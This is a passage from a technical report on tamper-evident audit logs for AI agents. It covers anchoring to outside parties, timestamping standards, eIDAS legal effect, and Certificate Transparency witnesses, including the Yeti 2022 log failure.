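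Zhao would test completeness by comparing the log with an independent record. In the email case, the auditor checks that every log entry has a matching delivery and that every delivery has a matching entry. A delivery with no entry suggests an omission. Both logs need a shared identifier for each email, and the gateway has to record which program sent it so that the auditor can tell whether an unmatched email came from the agent or from an employee.

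The comparison is much more useful for disproving completeness than for proving it. One unmatched email that certainly came from the agent shows that the log is incomplete. If all the emails match, the auditor learns only that the log contains every email that went through the gateway. Figuera's receipts have the same limit, since an agent that avoids the participating services generates no receipts. When an agent deletes something in the operator's own database, there may be no outside record to compare with the log.

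### Parallel histories

An operator can also keep ten logs of the same day, each giving a different account, and anchor all of them on time. If a dispute arises a year later, the operator can present the most flattering log and its anchors and delete the other nine. The verifier will find that every root matches and every date is genuine, but these checks don't show whether the operator anchored other logs for the same day.

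The operator has to prepare the versions before it knows which one it will need. To have two versions of each of ten actions available in every combination, it would need 2^10 = 1,024 logs. But two logs would often be enough: an accurate one, and one in which every risky action has an approval.

A customer can prevent this by agreeing on the log's identity with the operator in advance, for example in their contract. The identity should specify which key or account will send the anchors, where it will send them, and which agents the log covers. The outside party must then publish every anchor it receives under that identity, so that the verifier can fetch the full list and check that the log reproduces every root on it. If the operator has anchored ten logs under the agreed identity, the list will contain roots that the chosen log cannot reproduce. If it has anchored them under separate identities,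 the verifier accepts only the log under the agreed one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar rule for anchors on a blockchain. Each recorder publishes the account that sends its anchors and the address of the blockchain program that stores them, and the anchors are numbered. If two anchors from the same recorder have the same number, the earlier one counts and a conflicting later one is evidence of misbehaviour. They suggest that the operator could publish the recorder's identity in a signed manifest. The manifest also needs a reliable date, because without one an operator with ten identities could sign ten manifests and show only the one that suits it.

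A service that signs any hash it receives but keeps no public list cannot offer this protection, since nobody can tell how many roots the operator sent. The list must also be the same for everyone who asks, which is one reason to have several outside parties countersign the roots.

### The unanchored tail

The unanchored tail, which the operator can still edit, grows until the next anchor. For an agent that takes one action a second, its greatest length depends on the anchoring rule:

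| Anchoring rule | Longest tail, in entries | Longest tail, in time | Anchors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 3,600 | 1 hour | 24 |
| Every 1,000 entries | 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | about 86 |
| Every 100 entries | 100 | 100 seconds | 864 |
| Every 10 entries | 10 | 10 seconds | 8,640 |

These figures assume that the outside party records each root immediately. If the agent takes r actions a second, the operator sends a root every T seconds, and the outside party takes d seconds to record it, the tail can reach r × (T + d) entries. At one action a second and with a ten-minute delay, hourly anchoring leaves up to 4,200 entries exposed. Anchoring every 100 entries still leaves up to 700 exposed, so a slow outside party limits how much frequent anchoring can help.

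Anchoring only after a set number of entries works badly for an agent that acts rarely. If the agent logs one entry an hour, it takes more than four days to produce 100 entries, and the operator can edit the oldest ones throughout that time. An operator can avoid this by anchoring every 100 entries or every hour, whichever comes first. Cost need not prevent this. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring every 100 entries on a low-fee blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

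Brömme suggests anchoring routine messages in batches and anchoring high-impact events, such as approvals, privilege changes and data transfers, immediately. A gateway could also hold back a deletion until the outside party has recorded an anchor covering its approval. This would slow the agent down, but the operator could no longer add the approval after seeing the damage.

Short tails protect mainly against people who learn of a problem and then want to change the record. They protect less against software, because a program that looks for unapproved actions and adds an approval to each could finish well within 100 seconds. The altered entries would then look the same as entries that were false from the start.

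### Late and missing anchors

An operator that needs more time can delay the next anchor. Suppose the agent deletes the table at 14:10 and the operator, which normally anchors on the hour, finds out at 14:30. It skips the anchors at 15:00 and 16:00, rewrites the log, and anchors the new version at 17:00. By then the tail goes back to 14:00 and contains 10,800 entries. All the anchors match the rewritten log.

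If the operator has committed to a schedule in advance, the missing anchor at 15:00 is a warning. The schedule should require an anchor even when the agent has done nothing, with the same root and size as before. Otherwise the operator could explain any missing anchor by saying the agent was idle. Someone also has to watch for missing anchors. A customer could do this with a small program that queries the outside party once an hour and sends an alert if nothing new has arrived. A customer who gets an alert at 15:00 can ask for a copy of the log immediately, while the original entries may be gone by the time someone checks the dates a year later.

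A missing anchor does not prove misconduct. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the blockchain may be unavailable, in which case their agents keep running and the unanchored tail of the log grows until the connection returns. A stricter operator could stop its agents whenever an anchor fails. That would remove the excuse, but any outage at the outside party would then stop the agents too.

Brömme proposes regularly checking the stored records against their anchors, then hashing and anchoring the reports of those checks too. This would show when the checks took place and what they reported. But if the operator runs the checks, a customer has to trust the operator to have done them properly.

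### Withheld entries

A root without its log reveals nothing about what the agent did. The outside party holds 32 bytes and cannot tell whether they came from a log or from a random number generator. An operator that wants to withhold its log can claim that a disk failed. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the stored content is lost and nobody has another copy, it cannot be recovered from the anchor. They leave storage and disclosure to a separate agreement between the operator and its customers or regulator.

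Because the anchor records the log's size, the operator cannot cut the log off just before the deletion without detection. But the operator can still hand over a partial record. Like aiAuthZ, the Flight Recorder stores the full content of each action separately, encrypted if the operator chooses, and includes only its hash in the log. An auditor could therefore verify the whole log and still not learn what the deletion command was if the operator withheld or lost the key.

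Zhao's rules are lenient toward missing evidence. For another email in the invented case, the authorisation server's log for the relevant hour disappeared during a storage migration. The verdict for that email is "undecidable", and the audit has to name the missing record. This is fair to a firm that has had an accident, but a firm also does better by losing a damaging record than by producing it. A contract can change this incentive by stating that any entry the operator cannot produce counts against the operator. More directly, the customer or another outside party can receive a copy of each entry when the operator writes it.

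### When the actions took place

An anchor shows only the latest time its entries could have been written. If the outside party recorded the root at 15:00, the entries under it existed by then, but the operator could have written them at any earlier time, even before the previous anchor, and held them back.

To establish an earliest date for an entry, the operator can include in it a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the output of a randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at regular intervals. An entry that contains the number published at 14:10 cannot have been complete before 14:10. The outside party's signed receipt for the previous anchor would also work, because the operator could not have known the signature in advance.

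For example, an agent starts at noon, acts once a second and copies the latest beacon number into every log entry. The beacon publishes a new number each minute. Entry 7,830 is timestamped 14:10:30 and records the deletion of the table, with the customer's approval. It contains the beacon number from 14:10:00. The operator anchors every 100 entries, so the first anchor to include this entry covers 7,900 entries, and the outside party records it at 14:11:45. The operator must therefore have completed the entry between 14:10:00 and 14:11:45. If it learned of the deletion only at 14:30, it cannot have added the approval after that.

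With hourly anchors, the same entry could have been written at any time from 14:10 to 15:00. The operator could have added the approval at 14:30 and copied in the beacon number from 14:10, since old numbers remain public. The beacon does not protect against backdating, which only the anchor can limit.

The beacon helps with the opposite problem, records prepared in advance. On Monday, an operator could have an employee sign five statements that a person has reviewed the agent's work and found no problems, then anchor one each day, and every anchor would be on time. If each signature has to cover that day's beacon number, the employee cannot sign Friday's statement before Friday, though they can still sign it without reviewing anything.

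These limits apply to the writing of an entry, which may come later than the action it describes. The order of entries can also mislead. Brömme notes that when several agents send hashes to a blockchain at once, their order there may depend on fees and delays rather than on which agent acted first. He recommends a controller that numbers events before anchoring, but its numbers show only the order in which events reached it.

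The operator can date an action more closely by involving the other party. Suppose the database belongs to an outside provider. If the agent includes the 14:10:00 number in its deletion request and the provider keeps that request, the deletion must have happened after 14:10:00. If the provider signs a confirmation after deleting the table, and entry 7,830 contains that confirmation, the deletion must have happened before 14:11:45.

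## Newspaper notices and signed timestamps

An operator might pay the outside party to put an old date on a new root. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out to prevent this kind of collusion with a timestamping service that could not issue a false date even if it tried.

The simplest timestamping service keeps a dated copy of every document its clients send. It can read all of them, it needs more and more storage, and it may lose or damage some. If clients send a hash instead, the service cannot read the documents and needs little space. If the service also signs the hash together with the date and returns the result, the client holds the proof and the service doesn't need to keep anything. But the service and the client can still agree to backdate a document. Haber and Stornetta proposed two ways to prevent this.

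### Linking each timestamp to earlier ones

One way is to build the timestamps into a chain. Nobody can know in advance who will ask for the next timestamp or what hash they will send, so the service puts part of each certificate into the one after it. Certificate number n contains:

- its number, the time, the client's identification number and the client's hash
- the time, client number and hash from certificate n − 1
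- a hash of the linking information in certificate n − 1, which ties it to all the certificates before that

Once the next request has arrived, the service also tells the client who made it.

If an operator rewrites its agent's log in July and persuades the service to issue a certificate dated 3 March, other clients will already hold genuine certificates from that date. The certificate after the false one should contain the operator's hash, but it contains the hash of the client that actually came before it. A verifier can discover this by asking the next client for its certificate, and can continue with the clients after that. The service cannot postdate a certificate either, because it would have to include hashes that clients have not yet sent.

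The service could still invent a series of clients and certificates long enough that the verifier gives up before reaching a real client. The scheme also needs clients to keep their certificates for years. Haber and Stornetta ease the second problem by linking each request to the next several requests instead of just one, so a verifier can ask any of several clients.

### Letting the hash choose the signers

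Their other proposal needs no central service. The client feeds its hash into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short input into a long, unpredictable sequence. The client reads the output as a list of k other clients, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. The operator cannot choose friendly signers because the hash determines the list.

The operator can obtain a false date only by finding a hash that selects dishonest clients as all k signers. If a fraction ε of clients is dishonest, this takes (1/ε)^k attempts on average. With one client in ten dishonest and 20 signers, it takes 10^20 attempts. Even with nine in ten dishonest, it takes more than 10^22 attempts if there are 500 signers.

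Haber and Stornetta add that a forger would also need a plausible document behind the convenient hash. This requirement does little to protect an agent log, because an operator that adds random bytes to its entries for privacy can produce as many plausible versions of the log as it likes, each with a different hash. The number of signers therefore has to be large enough to prevent forgery without relying on this requirement.

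The paper also suggests timestamping a log. A company would hash each document it creates, add the hash to a daily log, and send only the log for timestamping at the end of the business day. A verifier could then detect altered or destroyed documents. Haber and Stornetta argue that this works because a company rarely knows on the day which documents will later incriminate it. Operators of AI agents are often in the same position with their log entries.

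### A hash in the Sunday paper

With a chain, a verifier may have to follow thousands of links to reach a certificate it trusts. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta replaced the chain with a Merkle tree in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). The service computes one root over all the hashes that arrive in a given period and publishes only that root. Each client keeps an inclusion proof for its own document.

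A Merkle root is a single short number, so it is easy to publish widely. Bayer and colleagues proposed printing at least one root a day in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. They also described how a company could chain its accounting entries and send only the final hash for each period to a timestamping service, as an operator does when it anchors an agent log.

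Haber and Stornetta were soon printing roots themselves. Haber wrote on 19 June 1994 that they had put weekly roots in the national edition of the Sunday *New York Times* for over two years, so printing must have started by mid-1992. May (1994) reposted his message to a cryptography mailing list in *coming soon*. The notice appeared under Public and Commercial Notices, and on 19 June it was on page 30 of the New York edition. Bellcore had by then spun off Surety Technologies to sell the service, and Surety planned to complete a tree more than once a minute.

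Surety's commercial chain dates from 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the current hash in the newspaper. In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber explains that every bit of the printed number depends on every request Surety has received since 1995. Each notice therefore commits the company to its entire history, not just the latest week.

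An operator who rewrote a log would have to change the printed number in every copy of the newspaper to avoid detection. Those copies are in homes, offices and libraries, and their owners have no connection with the operator or Surety. Surety also cannot easily show different histories to different clients, because all readers of the paper see the same number.

A verifier can check a timestamp without Surety's help, even if the company no longer exists. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* explains that a certificate and the matching printed value are enough, and that the Library of Congress is among the places that archive the newspaper. Letters Blogatory, a law blog, notes that the printed copy helps only if someone checks it at the library instead of trusting the number on a website.

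A weekly notice also dates entries only to within a week, and an agent that acts once a second writes 604,800 entries between one Sunday and the next. Surety's more frequent roots can date an entry to the minute, but the verifier has to take the exact minute on trust unless other people recorded those roots as they came out.

### One root and its token

Software can get a date much faster from an authority that signs it immediately than from a newspaper notice. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, standardised this method. The client sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result, called a token. The authority must use a trustworthy clock and a signing key reserved for timestamps. It checks only the hash's type and length, so it cannot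 tell what kind of data was hashed.

Cullis' *Audit chain TSA anchoring* (2026) documents software for AI agents that obtains such a token every hour. If an agent starts at noon and acts once a second, its log has 10,800 entries by 15:00. Cullis uses a hash chain, so the hash of the last entry, number 10,799 counting from 0, takes the place of a Merkle root.

1. **Request.** The software reads the last entry's hash, hashes it once more with SHA-256 and sends the result to the authority. The default is a free public service from DigiCert. Under the standard, a request may also include a nonce, a large random number that the authority must copy into its reply. A matching nonce shows that nobody has replayed an old reply.
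2. **Token.** The authority returns a signed token. The software checks that it contains the hash it sent.
3. **Storage.** The software saves the token in the operator's database, next to the entry's number and hash. Every export of the log includes the tokens.
4. **Later check.** The verifier's program rebuilds the hash of entry 10,799 from the exported log, hashes it again and compares it with the hash in the token. If the operator has since changed entry 7,830, the two will differ and the program reports tampering.

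The main fields of the token might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 of the last entry's hash | identifies the log |
| Time | 15:00:02 UTC | gives the latest date for the entries |
| Accuracy | 1 second | places the signing between 15:00:01 and 15:00:03 |
| Serial number | 48291 | distinguishes the token from the authority's others |
| Policy | a code number | identifies the rules the authority followed |

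One second is a realistic accuracy to assume for a time-stamping authority, since *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets it as the minimum in its baseline policy. If two authorities are each accurate to one second, the times in their tokens must be more than two seconds apart for a verifier to be sure which token came first.

The token has no field for the log size. Cullis stores the entry's number beside the token, where the signature does not protect it. An operator that anchors a Merkle root can protect the log size by hashing it together with the root and sending that hash to the authority.

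### What the operator can do with its own tokens

A verifier can accept a token from the operator because the operator cannot forge the authority's signature, but the verifier has to check that signature. The default check that Cullis documents compares the hashes and does not establish who signed the token. Only an extra option traces the signing certificate back to a trusted authority, and the operator configures which authorities count as trusted. Without the option, an operator could rewrite the log, make up a token with the right hash and an old date, and sign it with its own key. The verifier should turn the option on and decide for itself which authorities to trust.

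The choice of timestamping authority also matters, because a token from the operator's own authority shows only the time on the operator's clock. Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to run an authority for internal use, and Cullis lets the operator switch to a different authority, including an internal one.

A genuine signature also does not show that the operator has handed over every token. Suppose the agent deletes a table at 14:10:30, the log records this as entry 7,830, and the operator finds out at 15:30. The 15:00 token covers the true entry. The operator deletes that token, adds a false approval to the entry and rebuilds the chain, so the 16:00 token covers the false version. The database refuses changes to stored tokens, but an administrator can remove that rule.

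The verifier would notice that the 15:00 token is missing, but the operator could blame an outage. When the authority is unreachable, Cullis lets the log continue without an anchor and tries again an hour later. It records failed attempts in the log, but an operator rewriting the log can add a false record of one.

Cullis's claim that forging the history now requires forging the authority's signature is therefore true only of tokens that someone other than the operator already holds. If the software also sent each token to the customer on the hour, the customer would still have the 15:00 token even if the operator deleted its own copy.

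### A log dated 2020

A log can pass verification even when its timestamps are false. In *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that*, a developer named Sahir describes a test of Sasana, his open-source library for recording AI agent sessions. He wrote a new session in which every timestamp read 1 January 2020, then ran Sasana's verifier on it in 2026. The verifier reported the session as intact, with a valid hash chain, a complete record and no errors.

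The verifier labeled the session "non-authoritative evidence", so a careful reader had some warning. But nothing in the result showed that the date was six years off, because the software had no outside date to compare with the ones he typed in.

He then added a token from Freetsa, a free public authority in Germany. When a session opens, Sasana hashes the opening entry and sends the hash to Freetsa. It adds the returned token to the opening entry and hashes the entry again, so that all later entries depend on the token. In his test, the token was dated 18 June 2026 at 15:21:55. Such a token would have put a signed 2026 date in the session that claimed to be from 2020, and the operator could not have obtained one dated 2020. The operator could have left the token out, since Sasana continues without one if the authority is unreachable. In that case the verifier marks the timestamp check as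 "skipped", and nobody should rely on the date.

As Sahir describes it, Sasana gets a token only for the opening entry. The later entries depend on that token, so the operator must have written them after 15:21:55, but it could have done so at any time after that. A month later, the operator could keep the opening entry and its token, rewrite everything that follows and recompute the hashes. It could also open an empty session every day, collect the tokens, and later fill in a session for any of those days. Sahir therefore overstates the protection when he writes that reconstructing a log for a different time would require forging the authority's signature. A second token, covering the last entry, would set the latest time at which the operator could have written the log.

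Like Cullis's default, Sasana's built-in check compares the hashes but does not verify the authority's signature. Sahir acknowledges this, and he checked the signature separately with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program. He also argues that Article 12 of the EU AI Act calls for such external timestamps, though its text does not mention them.

### When the authority, its key or its certificate fails

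Linked roots in a newspaper and signed tokens fail in different ways.

| Problem | Linked roots in a newspaper | Signed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The service backdates a root for the operator | the roots already in print do not cover it | the token looks genuine |
| A thief steals the signing key | the check against print needs no key | the thief can sign any date |
| Years pass | the hash function may weaken | the certificate expires, and the hash function may weaken |
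| The operator hides some of its timestamps | nobody can list them | nobody can list them |

RFC 3161 does not link tokens to one another. Each has a unique serial number, but the standard does not require the numbers to run in order, so an authority could issue a backdated token without leaving a trace. A commercial authority would risk its business by doing so, which is a real deterrent, but a verifier cannot check that the authority never did it. An operator can offer better evidence by getting tokens for the same root from two unrelated authorities, since both would have to backdate their tokens to support a false date.

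A second token from another authority also helps if somebody steals the first authority's key. The first authority must then revoke the matching certificate. Adams and colleagues warn that from then on nobody can trust any token signed with that key, because a thief can backdate new ones. Even honest operators lose their evidence, though they may be able to recover it if the authority kept a record of every token it issued, or if another authority also timestamped the root.

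If an authority merely retires a key, its old tokens stay valid only if the revocation notice includes a reason. Otherwise, a verifier must reject every token signed with that key, so an administrator at the authority who omits the reason could invalidate years of an operator's anchors.

Certificates expire even when nothing goes wrong. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, specify how to keep timestamps valid in archives that may last 30 years or more. Their standard, RFC 4998, has two procedures:

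- **Timestamp renewal** is for an ageing certificate or signature method. The operator hashes the old token and gets a new token for it. The log itself can stay in storage. One new token can cover many old ones through a Merkle tree, so an operator could renew a year of hourly tokens, 8,760 of them, with a single request. Fourteen hashes would then connect any one of them to the new token.
- **Hash-tree renewal** is for a weakening hash function. The operator has to read the archived log again, hash it with a stronger function together with the old tokens, and get a new token for the result.

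The operator must renew a token before the old method fails. A renewed token is good evidence because the new date shows that the old token existed when nobody could forge it. If the operator waits until forgery is possible, the renewal shows only that somebody had the token, genuine or not, by the renewal date.

When a timestamp is renewed, the new one has to cover the document and the old certificate together. If it covers only the certificate, someone who can break the old hash function could find a second document with the same hash, and the renewed certificate would fit both. Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamping only the certificate in 1991, and Bayer and colleagues corrected the method a year later.

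An operator that keeps logs only for the six months required by the AI Act will rarely need to renew its timestamp tokens. In a dispute that lasts for years, an operator that would rather lose the evidence can let the tokens lapse, so a customer with copies should renew them itself.

Timestamp tokens do little against an operator that timestamps several versions of its log, even if the authority's key is secure and its clock is accurate. RFC 3161 forbids the authority to name the requester in a token and does not require a public list of tokens. The authority may know which account sent each request, but a verifier may not have access to those records. A printed root has the same weakness, because readers cannot tell from it how many hashes it covers or who sent them.

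### Legal weight in the European Union

In 1994, Haber knew of no court that had tested his timestamps. The European Union has since set rules on the legal effect of electronic timestamps in Article 41 of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic signatures and related services. A court may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it is not "qualified". If a timestamp is qualified, the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to them is intact.

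Article 42 of eIDAS sets three requirements for a qualified timestamp. It must bind the date to the data in a way that reasonably prevents undetected changes, it must use an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and a qualified trust service provider must sign or seal it, or use an equivalent method. The European Commission issued the technical rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* on 29 September 2025, four months after the eIDAS deadline.

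The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the customer, who has to show that the date on a qualified token is wrong. With a token from an unqualified authority, the operator may have to persuade the court that the authority's clock and key were reliable. An anchored log's token covers only a hash, so the operator must still show that the log produces that hash. The presumption does not cover whether the entries are true or complete. It can even help a dishonest operator that prepared and timestamped two logs, because the court will presume the date is correct for whichever log the operator presents.

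Since May 2024, eIDAS has also covered electronic ledgers, which are sequences of records kept in chronological order. Under Article 45k, as reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, a court presumes that records in a qualified ledger are intact and in their true order. *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires that a qualified trust service provider create and manage the ledger, that any later change be immediately detectable, and that the ledger establish where each record came from. The European Commission (2025) followed on 16 December with standards for distributed ledgers, which define "finality" as the point after which nobody can modify or remove a record.

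An operator's own database cannot be a qualified ledger, however good its hash chain, unless the operator is a qualified provider. But an operator could send its roots to a qualified ledger. Because such a ledger records the origin of each entry, verifiers could use it to find all the roots that one operator has anchored, which they cannot do with an RFC 3161 token. The operator would have to use a single agreed identity, and the provider would have to let verifiers search the ledger.

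## Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

A timestamping authority signs any hash it receives and does not track what the same operator sent before. Certificate Transparency, the largest working system of public Merkle logs, also makes it possible to check the sequence of roots. Its logs hold certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A company called a certificate authority signs each certificate, which ties a domain name to a public key. If an authority gives a stranger a certificate for a bank's domain, the stranger can pass off a fake site as the bank's. A public log lets the bank find that certificate and act on it.

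A dishonest log keeper could help an authority hide a bad certificate, so the keeper can't be taken on trust either. The keeper regularly publishes a signed root, which contains the Merkle root, the log size and the time. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a signed root as a commitment that the log has particular contents at a particular size.

Browsers give the authorities a reason to use the logs. Under the Chrome and Apple rules that Ayer summarises, a certificate needed receipts from two to five logs, depending on its lifetime. Each receipt is a log's signed promise to publish the certificate.

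### Who watches the logs

Monitors, which are programs that download every certificate in a log, do much of the checking. Ayer runs one called Cert Spotter, Google's Chrome team has its own, and Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* draws on Cloudflare's own monitoring. For each signed root of size n, a monitor recomputes the root from the first n entries and compares it with the signed one, much as a verifier checks an agent log against its anchors. It also looks for two signed roots with the same size but different hashes.

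| Watcher | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | all entries and the signed roots | whether the entries give the signed root at each size |
| Website owner | certificates for its own domain, often through a monitor | whether it ordered them |
| Browser | one certificate with its receipts | whether enough approved logs issued receipts |
| Witness | signed roots and consistency proofs, but no entries | whether each new root extends the last one |

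### Two signed roots for one size

Suppose a log has eight entries, and e4 is a certificate for a bank's domain that an authority issued to a stranger. The log's keeper wants the stranger's victims to accept e4 without the bank ever seeing it, so it builds a second version with a harmless certificate, e4′, in that position. It signs the roots of both versions, R8 and R8′, each with a log size of 8.

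- A victim's software receives R8 and e4, with an inclusion proof made up of L5, T67 and T03. The proof leads to R8, and the signature is valid.
- The bank's monitor receives R8′ and the eight entries of the second version. They hash to R8′, and the signature is valid. The monitor finds no suspicious certificate.

This is a split view. Neither verifier can detect it alone, because the keeper gave each one a root that matches the version it sees.

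If the two verifiers compare their signed roots, they find two different hashes for the same log size, both signed with the keeper's key. Anyone with the keeper's public key can confirm this without seeing any log entries. The keeper might claim that someone stole its key or that its software failed, but it cannot deny that its key signed two incompatible histories.

The evidence is almost as short when the sizes differ. Suppose the monitor holds a signed root for nine entries, R9′. The rule for splitting the tree gives R9′ = N(R8′, L8), so the monitor can publish R8′ and L8, and anyone can hash them together to get R9′. This proves that the nine-entry log begins with eight entries whose root is R8′, which contradicts the signed R8.

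A keeper also has to maintain a split view for as long as the log runs. Every later root it shows the victim must extend R8, every later root it shows the monitor must extend R8′, and no root can extend both. If either of them ever receives a root meant for the other, the consistency check will fail.

### Gossip between verifiers

Gossip is the practice of verifiers passing on the signed roots they have received:

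1. Each verifier saves the signed roots it gets from the keeper.
2. It sends them to other verifiers over a channel that the keeper does not control.
3. The recipients compare roots of equal size. For roots of different sizes, they ask the keeper for a consistency proof.
4. If two roots conflict, a verifier publishes both.

*Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, an essay about a service that logs software signatures, recommends posting the conflicting roots on a public forum. It also describes an attacker who controls a client's network connection and blocks every honest party that could have shown the client a different root. Gossip fails against such an attacker, and even when it works, it may expose the keeper only after the victim has relied on the false root.

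### How a witness countersigns

Countersigning moves the comparison to an earlier point. A verifier accepts a new root only if outside witnesses have signed it as well as the keeper. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The keeper sends the witness its new signed root, the size of the last root this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
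2. The witness looks up the log on its list of known logs and checks the keeper's signature.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on record.
4. It checks that the new root extends the one it remembers. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign and may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct. If the two sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
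5. It saves the new root, then returns its own signature with the time.

The witness has to compare sizes and save the root as a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave it with the smaller root on record after it had signed the larger one. The keeper could then rewrite the entries between the two sizes.

Suppose the operator from the earlier example gets a witness's signature on 10,800 entries at 15:00, then adds a false approval to one of them. At 16:00 a timestamping authority would sign the rewritten log's root, but a witness would require proof that the 14,400 entries extend the 10,800 it signed at 15:00, and the operator could not produce one. Deleting the operator's copy of the 15:00 signature would not help, because the witness keeps its own copy of the root.

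A witness also reduces the number of roots a verifier must check. With ordinary anchors, the verifier must check every root. An honest witness would have refused to sign if entries it had already covered had been edited, so its latest signature covers the whole sequence since it began watching the log. But the protocol requires the witness to store only the latest root, so an operator that wants to prove how old its early entries are has to keep the earlier countersigned roots itself.

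### How many witnesses must collude

According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting a split view takes several. With two honest witnesses, a keeper could send R8 to one and R8′ to the other. Both would sign because neither would have seen the conflicting root.

The usual remedy is an m-of-n rule, under which verifiers agree on a list of n witnesses and accept a root only if at least m of them have signed it. Any two groups of m witnesses from the list share at least 2m − n members. An honest witness never signs two incompatible roots, so the keeper can get both accepted only if every shared member colludes. This requires at least 2m − n colluding witnesses, or none if 2m − n is zero or less.

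With 15 witnesses, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must collude | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

If eight signatures are required, one dishonest witness can sign both roots while seven honest ones sign R8 and the other seven sign R8′. If twelve are required, nine witnesses would have to collude, but an outage at four would stop the log from getting any new root accepted.

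The arithmetic works only if all verifiers use the same list. If two verifiers use separate lists, a keeper can show them different versions of the log without corrupting anyone. A keeper could also leave monitors with an old but genuine root and show the newer entries only to its victims. The protocol's specification describes this problem, but its section on how monitors should obtain countersigned roots is still unfinished.

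Transparency.dev reports that fifteen ArmoredWitness devices are in use. These small machines have open-source hardware and software, and custodians in different places install and look after them. But one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and transparency.dev calls it the network's only "reputational unit". If that team sent malicious software to all fifteen devices, a twelve-of-fifteen rule would offer little protection. Somebody could catch such an update, because the team publishes its firmware releases in a log and lets outsiders reproduce the builds. Even so, a network run by several unrelated organisations would be safer.

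### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Most witnesses available to an agent operator are test services. In July 2025, *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* (Valsorda, 2025) announced an experimental witness as part of Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs. Valsorda suggested it for other transparency systems and for future designs of website certificates, which is consistent with today's certificate logs relying mainly on monitors.

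In 2026, Google had development and staging witnesses running and was still preparing a production one. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists testing and staging witnesses, plus a production witness with no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service has "decent odds of encountering bugs". None of the three organizations promises that these witnesses will be available when an operator needs a signature, though Google invites anyone who wants guaranteed service to get in touch.

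Capacity looks like less of an obstacle. IPng Networks tested its staging witness at 600 requests a second with 50,000 logs and normally limits it to 100 a second. If 50,000 operators each sent one root an hour, the witness would receive about 14 requests a second.

### The Yeti 2022 failure

On 30 June 2021 at 01:02 UTC, Cert Spotter raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log kept by the certificate authority DigiCert. The root computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed for that size. Ayer saw the alert the next morning and reported it to the mailing list that handles such problems. Google's Chrome team and another user of his open-source software had also noticed the mismatch. Later that day, Ayer traced it to entry 65,562,066, about 7,000 entries before the end of the tree.

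DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the root. Ayer tested this by calculating the correct hash of the entry and flipping each of its 256 bits in turn, and he found one of the results in the tree. The two hashes in his message to the mailing list differ only in their first byte, which is b7 in the correct hash and b6 in the one in the tree. He thought a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray, was the most likely cause.

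DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed a certificate that hashes to the damaged value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one. Signing a corrected root instead would have produced two different signed roots for a log of 65,569,149 entries, which is the evidence used to prove that a log keeper has presented a split view.

*Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) set the log's retirement for 21 July, three weeks after the alert. O'Brien wrote that there was no evidence DigiCert was to blame. Certificates already in use kept working because browsers had required each to carry a receipt from at least one other log.

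Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, and there have been more since. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced another log's retirement after unrecoverable errors. Two months later, in *Retire halloumi2026h2*, van Pelt (2025) reported that a software bug had written incorrect data to two entries in an IPng Networks log.

Cloudflare (2025) withdrew its request for browsers to accept some new logs 34 minutes after Google reported missing data, but outsiders may not notice a fault for months. Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022), a report on entries with incorrect timestamps, dates the last of the duplicate certificates involved to 10 December 2021 and the first email about the discrepancy to 22 March 2022.

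Monitors can also stop watching a log while it is still publishing entries. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* includes a report that a log due to shut down published 1,780 more entries in January 2022. Monitors that had stopped watching after the shutdown announcement missed them.

### A fault or an edit

The monitors could not at first distinguish the Yeti fault from tampering, because a mismatch does not show how much changed or why. If DigiCert had replaced entry 65,562,066 with another certificate after signing the root, Cert Spotter would have raised the same alert.

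Ayer could tell the difference because he compared the hashes of the single entry as well as the roots. The hashes of two different certificates usually differ in about half of their 256 bits. The chance that they differ in exactly one bit is 256 in 2^256, so the damaged hash almost certainly did not come from a substitute certificate.

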